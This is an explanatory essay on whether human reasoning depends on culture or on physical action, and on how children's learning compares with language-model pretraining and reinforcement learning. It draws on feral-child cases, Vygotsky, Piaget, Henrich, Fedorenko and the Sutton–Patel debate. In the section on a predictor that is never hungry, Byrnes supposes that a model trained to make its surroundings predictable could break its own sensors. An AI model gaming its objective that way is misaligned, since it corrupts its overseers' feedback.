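# Whether human reasoning depends on cultural input, and how human learning compares with language models trained on text

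## The argument from a child without culture

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about where the human ability to reason comes from. Every child who grows up in a family takes in a language, number words, stories and tools that other people made. Some scholars think that a child without any of these would reason poorly, even with a healthy brain. Others give more weight to what a child learns by handling objects and moving about, or to abilities present from birth. The disagreement now also bears on language models, which learn mostly from the written part of human culture. Training a model on text is rather like bringing up a child if people get most of their reasoning ability from culture, but much less so if they get most of it from acting on the physical world.

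Cultural input means everything a learner takes in that other people made or passed on, such as language, teaching, example, tools and writing. Reasoning means drawing conclusions that go beyond the information at hand. This definition is so broad that researchers can test a claim about reasoning only when the claim is about a specific ability, such as holding an exact number in mind or predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network (a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers) that learns to predict text and can then produce it. People often compare these models with children, and Kesting (2025), in *Large Language Models, Parrots, and Children*, finds such comparisons in discussions of both machine intelligence and creativity.

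### Hayy ibn Yaqzan and the royal experiments

In the twelfth century, the Andalusian philosopher and physician Ibn Tufayl wrote *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, a tale about a boy who grows up alone on an uninhabited island. When the gazelle that suckled him dies, he cuts open her body to find out what has left it. Through observation and inference, he goes on to learn about anatomy, the kinds of plants and animals, and the motions of the heavens, and eventually concludes that everything has a single necessary cause. He does all this without language, which he learns only as a grown man, when a religious hermit named Absal arrives from a neighbouring island. The two discover that Hayy's conclusions agree with Absal's scripture. Ibn Tufayl thus clearly stated the view that a solitary mind, with a body and a world to examine, can reason its way to philosophy. The tale is weak evidence for that view, because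 Hayy's discoveries are close to what Ibn Tufayl had read, above all in Avicenna.

Chroniclers report that several rulers tried something similar on real infants. Herodotus says the Egyptian king Psammetichus wanted to know which people was the oldest, so he gave two newborns to a shepherd and ordered that nobody speak in front of them. After two years they said *bekos*, the Phrygian word for bread, and the king concluded that the Phrygians were the oldest. The friar Salimbene, who was hostile to the emperor Frederick II, wrote that Frederick had nurses feed and bathe infants in silence, and that all the infants died. A Scottish chronicler says James IV sent two children to an island with a mute woman. Writers at the court of the Mughal emperor Akbar later described children who grew up among silent attendants and made noises but never spoke. *From The Forbidden Experiment to Little Communities*,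 a draft book chapter on isolated and feral children, treats the children in the silent house as figures of legend, like the abandoned infant who is certain to supplant the king. Even if all these reports were true, they would be poor evidence about reasoning, because no chronicler mentions anyone giving the children a problem to solve.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The argument took its recent form on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI and its risks, in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In that essay Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicts that a new kind of learning program, much closer to the brain, will one day overtake language models. Part of the case concerns the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which Byrnes regards as a more or less uniform learning system. Neuroscientists have published dozens of theories of how it works. Byrnes reasoned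 that if any of these were correct and complete, a simulation built on it would do what the cortex does, including inventing new sciences and founding large companies. Since no simulation comes close, Byrnes concluded that nobody has yet found the cortex's algorithm.

A commenter objected that this inference leaves out childhood. A human brain does none of those things either until it has had some five to fifteen years of training, much of it from adults who put in considerable effort. Even a perfectly accurate simulation of a brain would fail, the commenter argued, if nobody gave it a body, feedback and an upbringing. Byrnes replied that bright and energetic people do not need to be pushed through school, since with a library or the internet they will teach themselves mathematics or engineering to expert level. The commenter agreed but said this did not matter, and knew of several brilliant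 people with little conventional schooling but "no brilliant people who were feral children". Self-taught people still learned a language and many habits by imitating adults, and they live among books and artefacts that others made.

Byrnes conceded one point and changed the essay to claim only that a correct theory "could" yield such a simulation, given an adequate training environment among other things. He still denied that inheriting a culture is necessary, answering that children who grow up together without any grammatical language will create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language. He also guessed that a brain-like program would need, at a minimum, a simulated place in which to move around and stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the whole internet, especially YouTube. That environment is full of cultural input, so in practice the two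 largely agreed on what would produce a capable reasoner, though they disagreed about what the learning algorithm could do without such input.

The remark about feral children is weaker evidence than it sounds, because brilliant people are rare and very few feral children have been recorded. If one person in a thousand is brilliant and history records a hundred feral children, the expected number of brilliant feral children is 0.1, even if culture makes no difference. Stronger evidence is that the feral children whom researchers studied closely did not reach even ordinary ability. John Last, in *What Feral Children Can Teach Us About AI* (2024), notes that none of them mastered grammar, even after years of rehabilitation. But these children, including Victor of Aveyron and the American girl known as Genie, had been deprived of much more than culture.

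### How developers train a language model

Both sides of the dispute make claims about how language models are trained, which happens in stages that differ in kind. The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network starts with random values for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program then computes an error, normally −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text so far is "Good" and the next token is "morning". If the network gave "morning" a probability of 0.1, the error (using natural logarithms) is 2.3, and at 0.5 it would have been 0.7. The program shifts each weight slightly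 in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process across trillions of tokens.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, also use "good morning" to show how easy prediction can be. A system can learn that pair from little more than how often one word follows another. Predicting well across recipes, scientific findings and accounts of how people feel is harder. They argue that a large enough network with enough text reduces its error on such varied material only by modelling the structure behind the text, which is the world as people see it.

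The network's outputs during pretraining do not affect the text it receives next. Pretraining is therefore passive learning, in which the learner's choices do not affect the data it learns from. In interactive learning, the learner acts on an object or with another person and learns from the result.

In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or choosing a move in a board game, and a scoring rule gives the outcome a number called the reward. The training program then adjusts the system's weights to make the steps in high-reward attempts more probable and those in low-reward attempts less probable. The adjusted system makes the next attempts, so the training data depend on what the system does. Developers of the leading language models apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, so "training on text" describes only part of how those models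 acquire their abilities. Most of this trial and error still takes place in text and computer code, where a model can act and get a result, for example by trying a proof that fails, without handling a physical object.

In the discussion of *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, another LessWrong post, a critic points out that an environment also needs a scoring rule, which specifies how situations turn into losses or rewards, before it can serve as training data. The critic adds that much of a child's scoring rule comes from inside the child. Children play with one another because they have a drive to play, as many young animals do, and in most societies no adult makes them.

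### The two arguments in steps

The commenter on Byrnes's essay wanted to block one inference about brain simulations, and did not argue at length that language models grow up as people do. Joined to what Lupyan and colleagues hold about language, the remark on feral children becomes a longer argument, the argument from culture:

1. A child who receives no cultural input does not become an able reasoner, even with a healthy brain.
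2. So the abilities that mark out able human reasoners depend on cultural input.
3. Language carries much of that input, and written text preserves a large share of what language carries.
4. In pretraining, a language model learns from written text.
5. So a language model and a person draw their reasoning from the same source.
6. So training a model on text resembles human development.

Lupyan and colleagues make the strongest case that language carries the cultural input. They argue that a vocabulary is a product of collective intelligence, a store of thousands of abstractions that are far easier to learn than to reinvent. Very few people, if any, could invent words for exact numbers, yet children learn them readily once the words exist. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reaches a related view from the mathematics of next-token prediction. On this view, people have a highly compressed picture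 of the physical world, their writing reflects that picture, and a model that learns from the writing reproduces the picture rather than the world itself.

The opposing argument, from action, starts with what a child does:

1. From the first months of life a child acts on objects and people and perceives what happens.
2. Acting yields information that watching and reading do not. The child chooses what to try, and can separate what its own action changed from what would have happened anyway.
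3. Some human reasoning, above all about cause and effect, depends on information of this kind.
4. In pretraining, a model takes no actions, and people have fixed the text beforehand.
5. So pretraining lacks something on which human reasoning depends.
6. So training a model on text does not resemble human development, even if the text contained the whole of culture.

The critic in the *Nature less than nurture* discussion argues briefly that training a language model would not be analogous to childhood because the model has no body and takes no actions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended a broader version of this argument against the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. The argument also has a long history in cognitive science. According to Lupyan and colleagues, proponents in that tradition accept that people learn the chemical formula of water from language, but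 hold that the core of the concept, including the knowledge that water is wet, comes from dealing with water itself.

The argument is most open to challenge where it claims that reasoning about causes depends on the learner's own actions. Text is full of other people's actions and their results. Someone who reads that closing a valve stopped a leak has learned the outcome of an intervention without making one. Lupyan and colleagues cite work in which language models learned causal links that theorists had thought impossible to learn from passive observation, let alone from passive observation of language. In 2024, Last similarly reported that early models struggled with cause and effect and with new uses for familiar tools, tasks that seem to require a body, but that models began to struggle less as they grew more complex.

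The argument from culture has two weaknesses of its own. One is that it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Even if no child reasons well without cultural input, it does not follow that whatever receives cultural input will reason well. A house cat hears human conversation every day and perhaps learns its name. The learner must be able to use the input, and Lupyan and colleagues account for this by limiting their thesis to a "sufficiently powerful learning system". Physical interaction could also be necessary alongside culture, in which case the opening premises of both arguments would be true.

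The argument's other weak step is from a shared source to a shared development. Someone who has walked around a town for years and someone who knows it from a map will give the same directions, but when the council closes a street, the walker may remember a gap in a fence that no map records. Similarly, a common source guarantees overlap in what two learners know, but not in how they learned it, how much material they needed or how well they cope outside it. Lupyan and colleagues acknowledge that models take in orders of magnitude more language than any person, and warn against overly strict analogies for that reason. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that the models of the time "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, and if the difference persists in newer models, then models and children learn from their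 shared source in different ways.

### Four senses of "necessary"

Byrnes and the commenter could both be right about much, because "humans need culture to reason" has at least four meanings. The strongest is that no reasoning of any kind is possible without cultural input. Anyone who believes this must deny that a crow or a six-month-old infant ever draws a conclusion. Lupyan and colleagues do not believe it. They expect nonlinguistic input to be enough for the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, and to work better than language in most cases.

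A more defensible claim is that culture is necessary for particular abilities. The standard example is that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that counts. Lupyan and colleagues extend the claim to machines and predict that an AI system without language would have trouble drawing analogies, understanding other minds in a sophisticated way, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. To test this, researchers would have to compare networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data.

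A person might also be able to work out such an ability unaided, but need more than eighty years to do it. The commenter relied on this point about speed when observing that nobody invented language the way a computer scientist invents an algorithm. Language probably emerged over centuries or millennia, so it would be unreasonable to expect a program to invent one without a comparable amount of computation in an environment where language is useful.

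Byrnes's reply about Nicaragua raises another distinction, between a lone individual and a group. The deaf children there had one another. Their case is strong evidence that a group can have a language without inheriting one, and it suggests that the process can take far less than millennia. It doesn't test the claim that a child entirely alone would get nowhere, for which feral children are the relevant cases. The Nicaraguan children also had some culture, since they lived among adults, tools and customs, but they lacked an established language that they could perceive.

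The problem of the first inventors applies only to the strongest claim, that there is no reasoning at all without culture. The people who made the first tool worth copying and used the first word had no culture to learn from. If all reasoning requires culture, they could not reason, and it is hard to see how culture began. The natural answer, that culture began with very little and built up, is inconsistent with the strong claim because it requires at least a little reasoning before there was any culture.

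A crude formula shows how small the concession can be. Let R be how well a generation reasons and C the stock of culture it inherits, with R = a + bC, where a is what people can do with no inheritance and b is how much each unit of culture helps. Each generation then adds kR to the stock, which starts empty. If a is zero, R and C stay at zero. If a is above zero, generation n reasons at a(1 + bk)ⁿ⁻¹. With a gain of 1 percent per generation, the thousandth generation reasons about 20,000 times as well as the first. Almost all of its ability comes from culture, but none of it would exist if a were zero. The formula ignores forgetting and treats reasoning as one quantity, which it is not. Even so, it shows that nearly all human reasoning could depend on culture without culture being necessary for reasoning as such. The size of a for each ability has to be found from evidence. Ibn Tufayl in effect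 assumed it was large enough for one man to reach philosophy without any inherited culture.

### Who has had which input

A learner can have culture, physical interaction, both or neither. Machines fit some of these combinations better than living things do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, though people gave it the rules and it could act only within the game. Engineers can also let a system that has learned from text act in an environment. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) treats language models as imperfect "cultural models", because their training text contains information about people's values, norms and history, and proposes that agents which set their own goals should learn from them. In AlfWorld, one of the systems it discusses, a planner learns in a text-only world and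 then sets sub-goals for a second program to carry out in a simulated household.

| | With physical interaction | Without physical interaction |
|---|---|---|
| With cultural input | Nearly all people; apes that grow up in human homes; AlfWorld, in simulation | A language model after pretraining; no human being |
| Without cultural input | Many wild animals, though some learn traditions from one another; Hayy, in fiction; Victor, approximately; AlphaZero, on a board | A network with random weights, before any training; Genie came nearer to this than most children |

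One would compare learners along the top row to find out what physical interaction adds, and learners down the left-hand column to find out what culture adds. The popular comparison, between Victor and a language model, runs along the diagonal. Last describes Victor as a mind without language and the language model as the opposite, "language, without a mind". The two differ in both inputs and in their whole construction, so comparing them cannot show which input made the difference. Genie's case has a related problem because her father kept her from conversation and, for much of the time, from moving about. One would expect her later difficulties under either argument.

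## Theories of what culture and action contribute

Psychologists who agree that a child without culture would be badly off disagree about what the child would lack: a way of thinking, a stock of techniques, some useful words, or only the information that other people would have passed on. These views are easier to compare when applied to one small problem. An experimenter sets out seven pebbles, lets a person look at them for a while, covers them, and shows by gesture that the person should lay out a matching set from a large pile.

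While the pebbles are in view, anyone can solve the problem by putting a new pebble beside each old one. Once they are covered, the person needs something that stands for the set, such as the word "seven", seven raised fingers, seven scratches on a stick, or a memory of the pattern as two threes and a one. Someone with none of these has to rely on a rough sense of quantity, which people share with many animals and which gets less precise as sets get larger. Suppose an adult's guesses for n pebbles scatter around n with a standard deviation of 0.15n, a plausible figure. The adult would lay out two pebbles correctly about 90 percent of the time, and seven about 37 percent of the time. A single success with seven could therefore easily be luck, and only a long run of successes would be strong evidence that someone is doing more than estimating.

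### Theories that give culture the larger part

In *The problem of the environment* (1935), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky imagined children who develop their idea of number only among other children, without exposure to adult arithmetic. He expected that even the mathematically gifted ones would not get far.

Vygotsky argued that childhood differs from other kinds of development because children grow up around people who already have the abilities they are developing. The first humans had no more advanced humans to guide them, but a baby who can say only single words has a mother who speaks in full sentences, and her speech influences the baby's from the beginning. Vygotsky called the adult version of an ability the ideal form, and argued that the ability stays stunted in children who don't encounter it. In his account, children first take part in an activity with someone else and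 only later do it alone. Speech begins as conversation, then becomes a way for children to direct themselves, and finally becomes the silent inner speech that adults use in thinking.

On this account, a child first counts pebbles with an adult, then aloud alone, and finally in silence. Elsewhere Vygotsky described cultural development as learning to control one's own behaviour with signs, as when a child uses a map or a plan to remember something. A finger raised for each pebble is also such a sign. Nobody would have shown someone who grew up alone that a finger can stand for a pebble.

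Vygotsky's evidence was weak. He pointed to day nurseries, where many children share one teacher and begin to speak later than children at home, but this suggests only that conversation with adults helps children speak sooner. He also thought the signing that deaf children develop among themselves was impoverished, which is hard to maintain now that deaf children in Nicaragua have created a full sign language. His contrast between childhood and history also doesn't explain how people first developed number words, which they did over many generations with no ideal form to guide them.

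The psychologist Michael Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich start from that longer process. Both stress cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent. According to Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, Tomasello traces what is special about people to shared intentionality rather than to language. Shared intentionality is the ability to pursue a goal jointly with someone else, with each aware that the other is doing so. Henrich puts more weight on faithful copying. Copying could matter so much because it reduces trial and error. If a technique has ten steps and four plausible ways of doing each, only one of which works, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Someone who tries one a day could need 2,900 years. A person who copies nine steps from a successful elder and varies the tenth needs at most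 four days.

By the same arithmetic, the argument is weaker when a person can tell after each step whether it worked. Forty trials are then enough to learn the whole technique without an elder. Matching pebbles to fingers has few steps and gives a quick result, so Henrich's theory allows that a clever adult who grew up alone could manage seven, though seventy would be harder.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, goes further and argues that culture supplies some of the mental machinery as well as the knowledge it works on. She calls these learned mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved by natural selection, yet literate adults have a patch of cortex that specialises in written words. Heyes thinks that imitation, the understanding of other minds and language itself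 develop in a similar way. Extending the argument from reading to imitation is disputable, because most children need lessons to read but start copying people without any. Her view differs from Henrich and Tomasello's in what it implies for someone who grew up alone and then joined a village. If the ability to copy is largely inborn, as Henrich and Tomasello suppose, the newcomer should soon pick up the villagers' way of counting, whereas if Heyes is right, the newcomer would first have to learn how to copy.

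Lupyan and colleagues regard a vocabulary as a stock of ready-made abstractions. In their view, the solitary person lacks the word "seven" and so lacks an easy way to keep that quantity in mind. They support the general claim with experiments on adults. People learn categories more easily when the categories have names, even when their nonverbal experience of the categories is the same. When experimenters interfere with people's use of language during a task, people get worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object. These experiments show that language helps adults who already have it, but not how well someone who never had language could reason.

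The philosopher Rothschild argues that such abstractions should help any learner, human or artificial, because language discards most of what a scene contains and keeps what people care about. The word "seven", for example, drops the colour, size and position of the pebbles. Thirty seconds of a poor video call take up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. Prediction is easier in the compressed form. Even a black-and-white picture of ten dots by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, whereas a language model picks its next token from a list of perhaps a hundred thousand. (Rothschild notes that the difficulty depends on how probability is spread over the possibilities, but language is highly predictable in that respect too.) He concludes that language makes some kinds of inference far more tractable, but does not claim that it is necessary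 for them.

### Theories that give culture less

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, holds that children begin with core knowledge, a small set of abilities for handling objects, number, space and agents that are present from birth or soon after. Her best evidence comes from infants, who have had little time to learn from anyone. For number, core knowledge consists of a rough sense of quantity and a separate ability to keep exact track of three or four objects. Neither can represent exactly seven. Spelke proposes that language combines the two, and in a 2003 passage quoted by Rothschild she describes natural languages as "a unique system for combining flexibly the representations they share with other animals". So although she thinks much more is innate than Vygotsky did, she too should expect a person without language to succeed with two pebbles and fail with seven.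 Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations*, defend the related view that children build the rules of counting from their exact grasp of small sets.

Children of 32 to 36 months who know no number word above four can keep track of five or six puppets when experimenters give them cues for matching each puppet to something else. They lose track when the experimenters add a puppet, remove one or swap one for another. These children can use matching before they know the words for five and six, though they have probably heard people count all their lives.

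The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the main role to action. In *Genetic Epistemology* (1968), he rejected the idea that knowledge is a copy of reality, because people could check the copy only if they already knew the original. He held that people know an object by acting on it and finding out what their actions change. His example came from a mathematician friend, who as a small boy had counted ten pebbles in a row. The boy counted them again from the other end, then arranged them in a circle and counted them in both directions, and was astonished to get ten every time. He could not have learned this from the pebbles' weight or colour. He had put the pebbles in order himself, and he learned that the order did not affect the total. Piaget concluded that logic and mathematics grow out of the ways people coordinate their actions, for example by joining things, putting them in sequence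 or pairing them off. If children coordinate actions in these ways before they speak, logic cannot derive from language alone.

The problem of the hidden pebbles requires pairing off, so on Piaget's account a solitary person who had handled plenty of objects might well solve it. But the boy in the story was counting with number words he had learned from other people, and he used them to discover a fact about counting through his own action. The story therefore fits Vygotsky's account almost as well as Piaget's. The two men never had that argument in person. In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, Piaget (1962) expressed sadness at discovering Vygotsky's book 25 years late, after Vygotsky had died.

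For Piaget, too, a four-year-old might count out seven pebbles perfectly without understanding number. As Sarnecka and Wright (2013) explain, he thought that understanding number meant grasping that two sets are equal exactly when their members pair off one to one. In his best-known test of number, a child agrees that two rows of counters are equal, and the experimenter then spreads one row out. Children younger than five or six tend to say that the longer row now has more. According to Le Corre and Carey, Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel replied in 1978 that a child who counts can already represent the natural numbers, provided that the child keeps the words in a fixed order, gives each object one word, and takes the last word as the size of the set.

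Piaget's view implies that people with very little language should still develop logical thought. Millar gave four tests of formal thinking, the abstract reasoning that Piaget thought develops in adolescence, to twelve deaf people who understood very little language. Six passed at least one test, which supports Piaget, though passing one of four is a lenient standard. *Sociomoral Reasoning in Congenitally deaf children as a function of cognitive maturity* reports that 70 deaf children aged 7 to 13 developed more slowly than hearing children on three of Piaget's tasks. Deaf children can handle objects as much as other children do, so the delay is hard to explain with a theory based on action alone.

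Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language lets people share thoughts they can have without it. They accept that children without language suffer because they miss a major source of information, but maintain that these children can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes. The word "nine" can compress the sight of nine objects, but they point out that the digit 9 does the same, and that people doing mathematics do not use the brain's language areas. By this reasoning, a person without language should be able to match seven pebbles using any lasting symbol.

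But digits are also something other people invented. Fedorenko and colleagues deny that thought requires language, though they believe humans would probably not have succeeded as a species without cumulative culture, which language made possible. They disagree with Lupyan about language, but their view of culture is close to Henrich's.

Most of these theories suggest that a person without culture would do badly with seven pebbles. They differ more on what would fix the problem.

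| Theory | What the person lacks | Help that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Vygotsky | Signs first used with someone else | Counting together with an adult, many times |
| Tomasello and Henrich | A technique that others worked out | A demonstration to copy |
| Heyes | The technique, and skill in copying | Practice in copying, then a demonstration |
| Lupyan and colleagues | A ready-made concept of seven | Number words |
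| Spelke | A link between small exact numbers and large rough ones | A language that includes number words |
| Piaget | Perhaps nothing | Time to arrange and pair off objects |
| Fedorenko and colleagues | Information from other people | Any lasting symbol, such as a tally |

### Aphasia and brain imaging

Fedorenko and colleagues rely most on evidence from adults with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their vocabulary as well as their grammar, can still do arithmetic and algebra, reason logically, work out causes, navigate and understand what another person believes. If those abilities depended on language, these people should have lost them too. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can have an intellectual disability while their language is close to typical.

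Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. Researchers first locate each volunteer's language areas, for example by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences and while they read made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas during a task that involves no sentences. The areas show little activity while people calculate, follow a logical argument, read computer code or consider what someone else is thinking. Other networks become active instead. Judging pictures of events is a partial exception, and it shows why both methods are needed. The language areas do respond during this task, though less than they do to sentences. But people with aphasia do as well as anyone else on a nonverbal test of this kind, so the areas can be active during a task that does not depend on them.

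Lupyan and colleagues cite findings that people with aphasia tend to do worse on supposedly nonverbal reasoning tests and have trouble picking out a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thought, so a stroke often damages both. For adults, Fedorenko and colleagues have the stronger argument. A few people who reason well with almost no language are enough to show that such reasoning can proceed without it, whereas a lower average among people with aphasia has several possible explanations. Their answer doesn't explain why healthy people do worse when experimenters interfere with their use of language, but language may have been helpful in those experiments without being necessary.

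The role of language in development is a separate question. Lupyan and colleagues argue that language processing becomes specialised, and separates from the rest of thought, as people gain practice in it. Adults who lose their language in a stroke at sixty have already had decades of use from it, much as someone who learned to type with a keyboard chart on the wall can later throw the chart away. Understanding of other minds fits this pattern well. Adults with aphasia show no marked trouble with it, while deaf children without a conventional sign language do, as one would expect if children need language to acquire the ability but adults do not need language to use it.

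Researchers have found circuits in language models that specialise in tasks such as making a verb agree with its noun, and a model probably uses quite different circuits to suggest a diagnosis. Lupyan and colleagues say it would be a mistake to infer that the model's skill at diagnosis is independent of language. A network known to have learned everything from text can still have separate parts for grammar and medicine, so finding separate parts in an adult brain does not tell us what the brain learned from.

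Fedorenko and colleagues have two replies about development. The first is that language areas are already distinct in young children, but the evidence for this begins at about age four, after most children have heard speech for years. They list what happens between six months and three years as an open question, because children that young are difficult to scan. The second reply, that people who grew up deprived of language can still reason in complex ways, is directly relevant and stronger. But Fedorenko and colleagues concede that some kinds of reasoning develop late in these people. These people also had families, tools and customs to learn from.

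### Sutton and Patel on how children learn

All these psychologists accept that children learn a great deal from other people. Richard Sutton thinks such learning gets far too much attention. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 conversation, Patel suggested that children begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton denied this, saying that in their first six months infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone giving them examples of how to do it. Patel answered that babies try to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton agreed that an infant may want to make the same sound, but said it has no example of the actions required.

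A baby who hears "mama" learns what the word should sound like but not how to move its tongue to say it, so imitation in children involves a good deal of trial and error. It is still imitation, since babies in Osaka and Lagos end up making different sounds. A language model in pretraining, by contrast, receives the exact token it should have produced.

Patel then raised school, which looks like training data. Sutton first said that normal life never supplies examples of what one should do. He then withdrew the "never" but called formal schooling an exception that nobody should base a theory on. He observed that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. In his view, animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, with no basic process of imitation. He called language "just a small veneer on the surface" and said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost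 all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and cited Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter must know how to make the bait, where to find the seal and how to prepare the food so that it is not poisonous. Nobody can reason all this out alone, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps adjust a detail. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called such learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction.

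By this point Sutton and Patel agreed about the seal example but disagreed about what "small" measures. Copying may well be a small, late addition to a learning mechanism that squirrels and people share, yet it enormously expands what the learner can do. Sutton wants to understand the mechanism, while Patel wants to explain achievements such as the moon landing, and how much copying adds to the mechanism does not settle how much it adds to those achievements. The pebble example illustrates the difference, because a complete theory of squirrels would probably not explain how a six-year-old lays out exactly seven pebbles.

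Sutton also objected that a language model predicts what a person would say, while a model of the world predicts what will happen. He argued that a language model has no goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing outside it, and that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. Patel countered that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had the goal of solving the problem. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because one can work out its consequences by computation, but has to learn those of the physical world from experience.

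In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later tried to present the strongest version of Sutton's case. On this account, a language model trains on the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience, then learns nothing while people use it. Even the environments for its reinforcement learning are made by people. Patel disagreed mainly because he thought imitation learning and reinforcement learning were continuous. He argued that next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, in which the network guesses and is rewarded according to how good the guess was.

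Algebra supports Patel's argument only in part. Let p again be the network's probability for the correct next token. If the network guessed at random according to its own probabilities, and received 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, its average reward would be p, and reinforcement learning would adjust the weights to raise p. Pretraining adjusts them to raise log p. For a single token, the two adjustments point in the same direction, as Patel's argument requires. Their sizes differ, because the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. At p = 0.01, the pretraining adjustment is a hundred times as large. The text shows the network the right token every time, whereas a learner by trial and error would find it on average once in a hundred attempts. The two methods are therefore related, but text gives the learner the answers, which Sutton says animals do not get. The algebra also does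 not affect his complaint that the guess has no influence on what comes next.

Patel also argued, independently of the algebra, that no one could have trained a model to win Olympiad gold by trial and error from a blank start, because it would never have produced a correct answer to reward. He borrowed a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels, which will run out but got industrial society far enough to build solar panels. He thought that people's inheritance of language, law and technology is closer to imitation than to trial and error from scratch, though he granted that no machine learning method quite matches it. The order also differs, since creatures with goals evolved first and then learned to imitate selectively, while developers first make an imitator and then train it towards goals. Patel conceded that Sutton had identified real gaps in language models, above all that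 they do not keep learning and need far too much data.

### A predictor that is never hungry

Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* proposes that upbringing matters more than design for a sufficiently capable AI. In the discussion below it, Byrnes argues the point about goals by imagining an AI that watches a loving family through a video camera and learns only to predict what comes next. When the mother says "How are" and presses a button, the AI completes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It would learn when other people say they are hungry, but it would never say it was hungry out of hunger of its own. If its makers added an internal hunger signal, Byrnes argues, the AI would learn to ignore the signal because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video.

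That last step is slightly too strong. Suppose the signal is a low battery, and the mother plugs the machine in whenever its warning light comes on. The signal now predicts that she will walk towards the camera, so training will teach the system to use it to forecast her walk. But the system won't learn to ask to be plugged in unless its training data pairs the signal with a request, or its makers reward it for getting the battery charged.

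Viteri answered that a body is probably irrelevant and that predicting a token is an action like any other. Viteri said one could let a model write out actions and train it on the observations that follow. Such a model would learn to choose actions that made its surroundings predictable. Byrnes replied that the most direct way to do that would be for the model to break its own sensors, which children do not do. Byrnes also imagined a chess program that wanders around a family home until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. Its experience would be nothing like that of a child growing up in the same house.

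These examples are strong evidence that prediction alone could not reproduce a human upbringing, but much weaker evidence that it could not reproduce human reasoning, because a system can lay out seven pebbles without having an appetite.

### Models as part of culture

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that others have gathered. They reject the assumption, made when a language model is compared with a child, that the two are the same general sort of learner. A market price summarizes more facts about supply and demand than any one buyer knows. A model similarly summarizes an enormous body of text, with some loss of detail, and lets people rearrange it. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a job application is in effect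 drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

Shalizi, a statistician and one of these four writers, states their view more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi calls language models a new form of information retrieval and borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored up, as in the alphabet. In Shalizi's opinion, models offer stored intellect and no live intelligence. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper in the same line, calls it a category error to regard models as self-motivated agents in the making.

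If this is right, a language model is a form of cultural input, like number words and books, rather than a learner. People and models would still draw on the same source, as the argument from culture holds, but its conclusion that they develop alike would not follow. Farrell and colleagues add that somebody has to produce what others copy. In their account, people observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals, and "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training text and least accurate in rare or new ones. Researchers have examined this prediction by comparing children with models on new uses for tools.

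Comparing a language model to a library explains well where the model's knowledge comes from, but it explains less well what the model does. A library contains instructions for counting, but it cannot count a pile of pebbles or solve a new Olympiad problem. Shalizi denies that language models are reasoning systems at all. Yet one can test a system for reasoning without first deciding whether it is an agent, and a model passes the test if it produces a correct proof for a problem that was not in its training text.

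## Children raised in isolation or in institutions

Researchers cannot ethically raise a child in isolation to test these theories. The nearest evidence comes from a handful of children whose families hid or abandoned them, and from the many thousands who spent their early years in badly run orphanages. The first group is far better known, and people who mention feral children are probably thinking of Victor of Aveyron or Genie, but researchers have learned more from the orphanage children.

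### Victor and Genie

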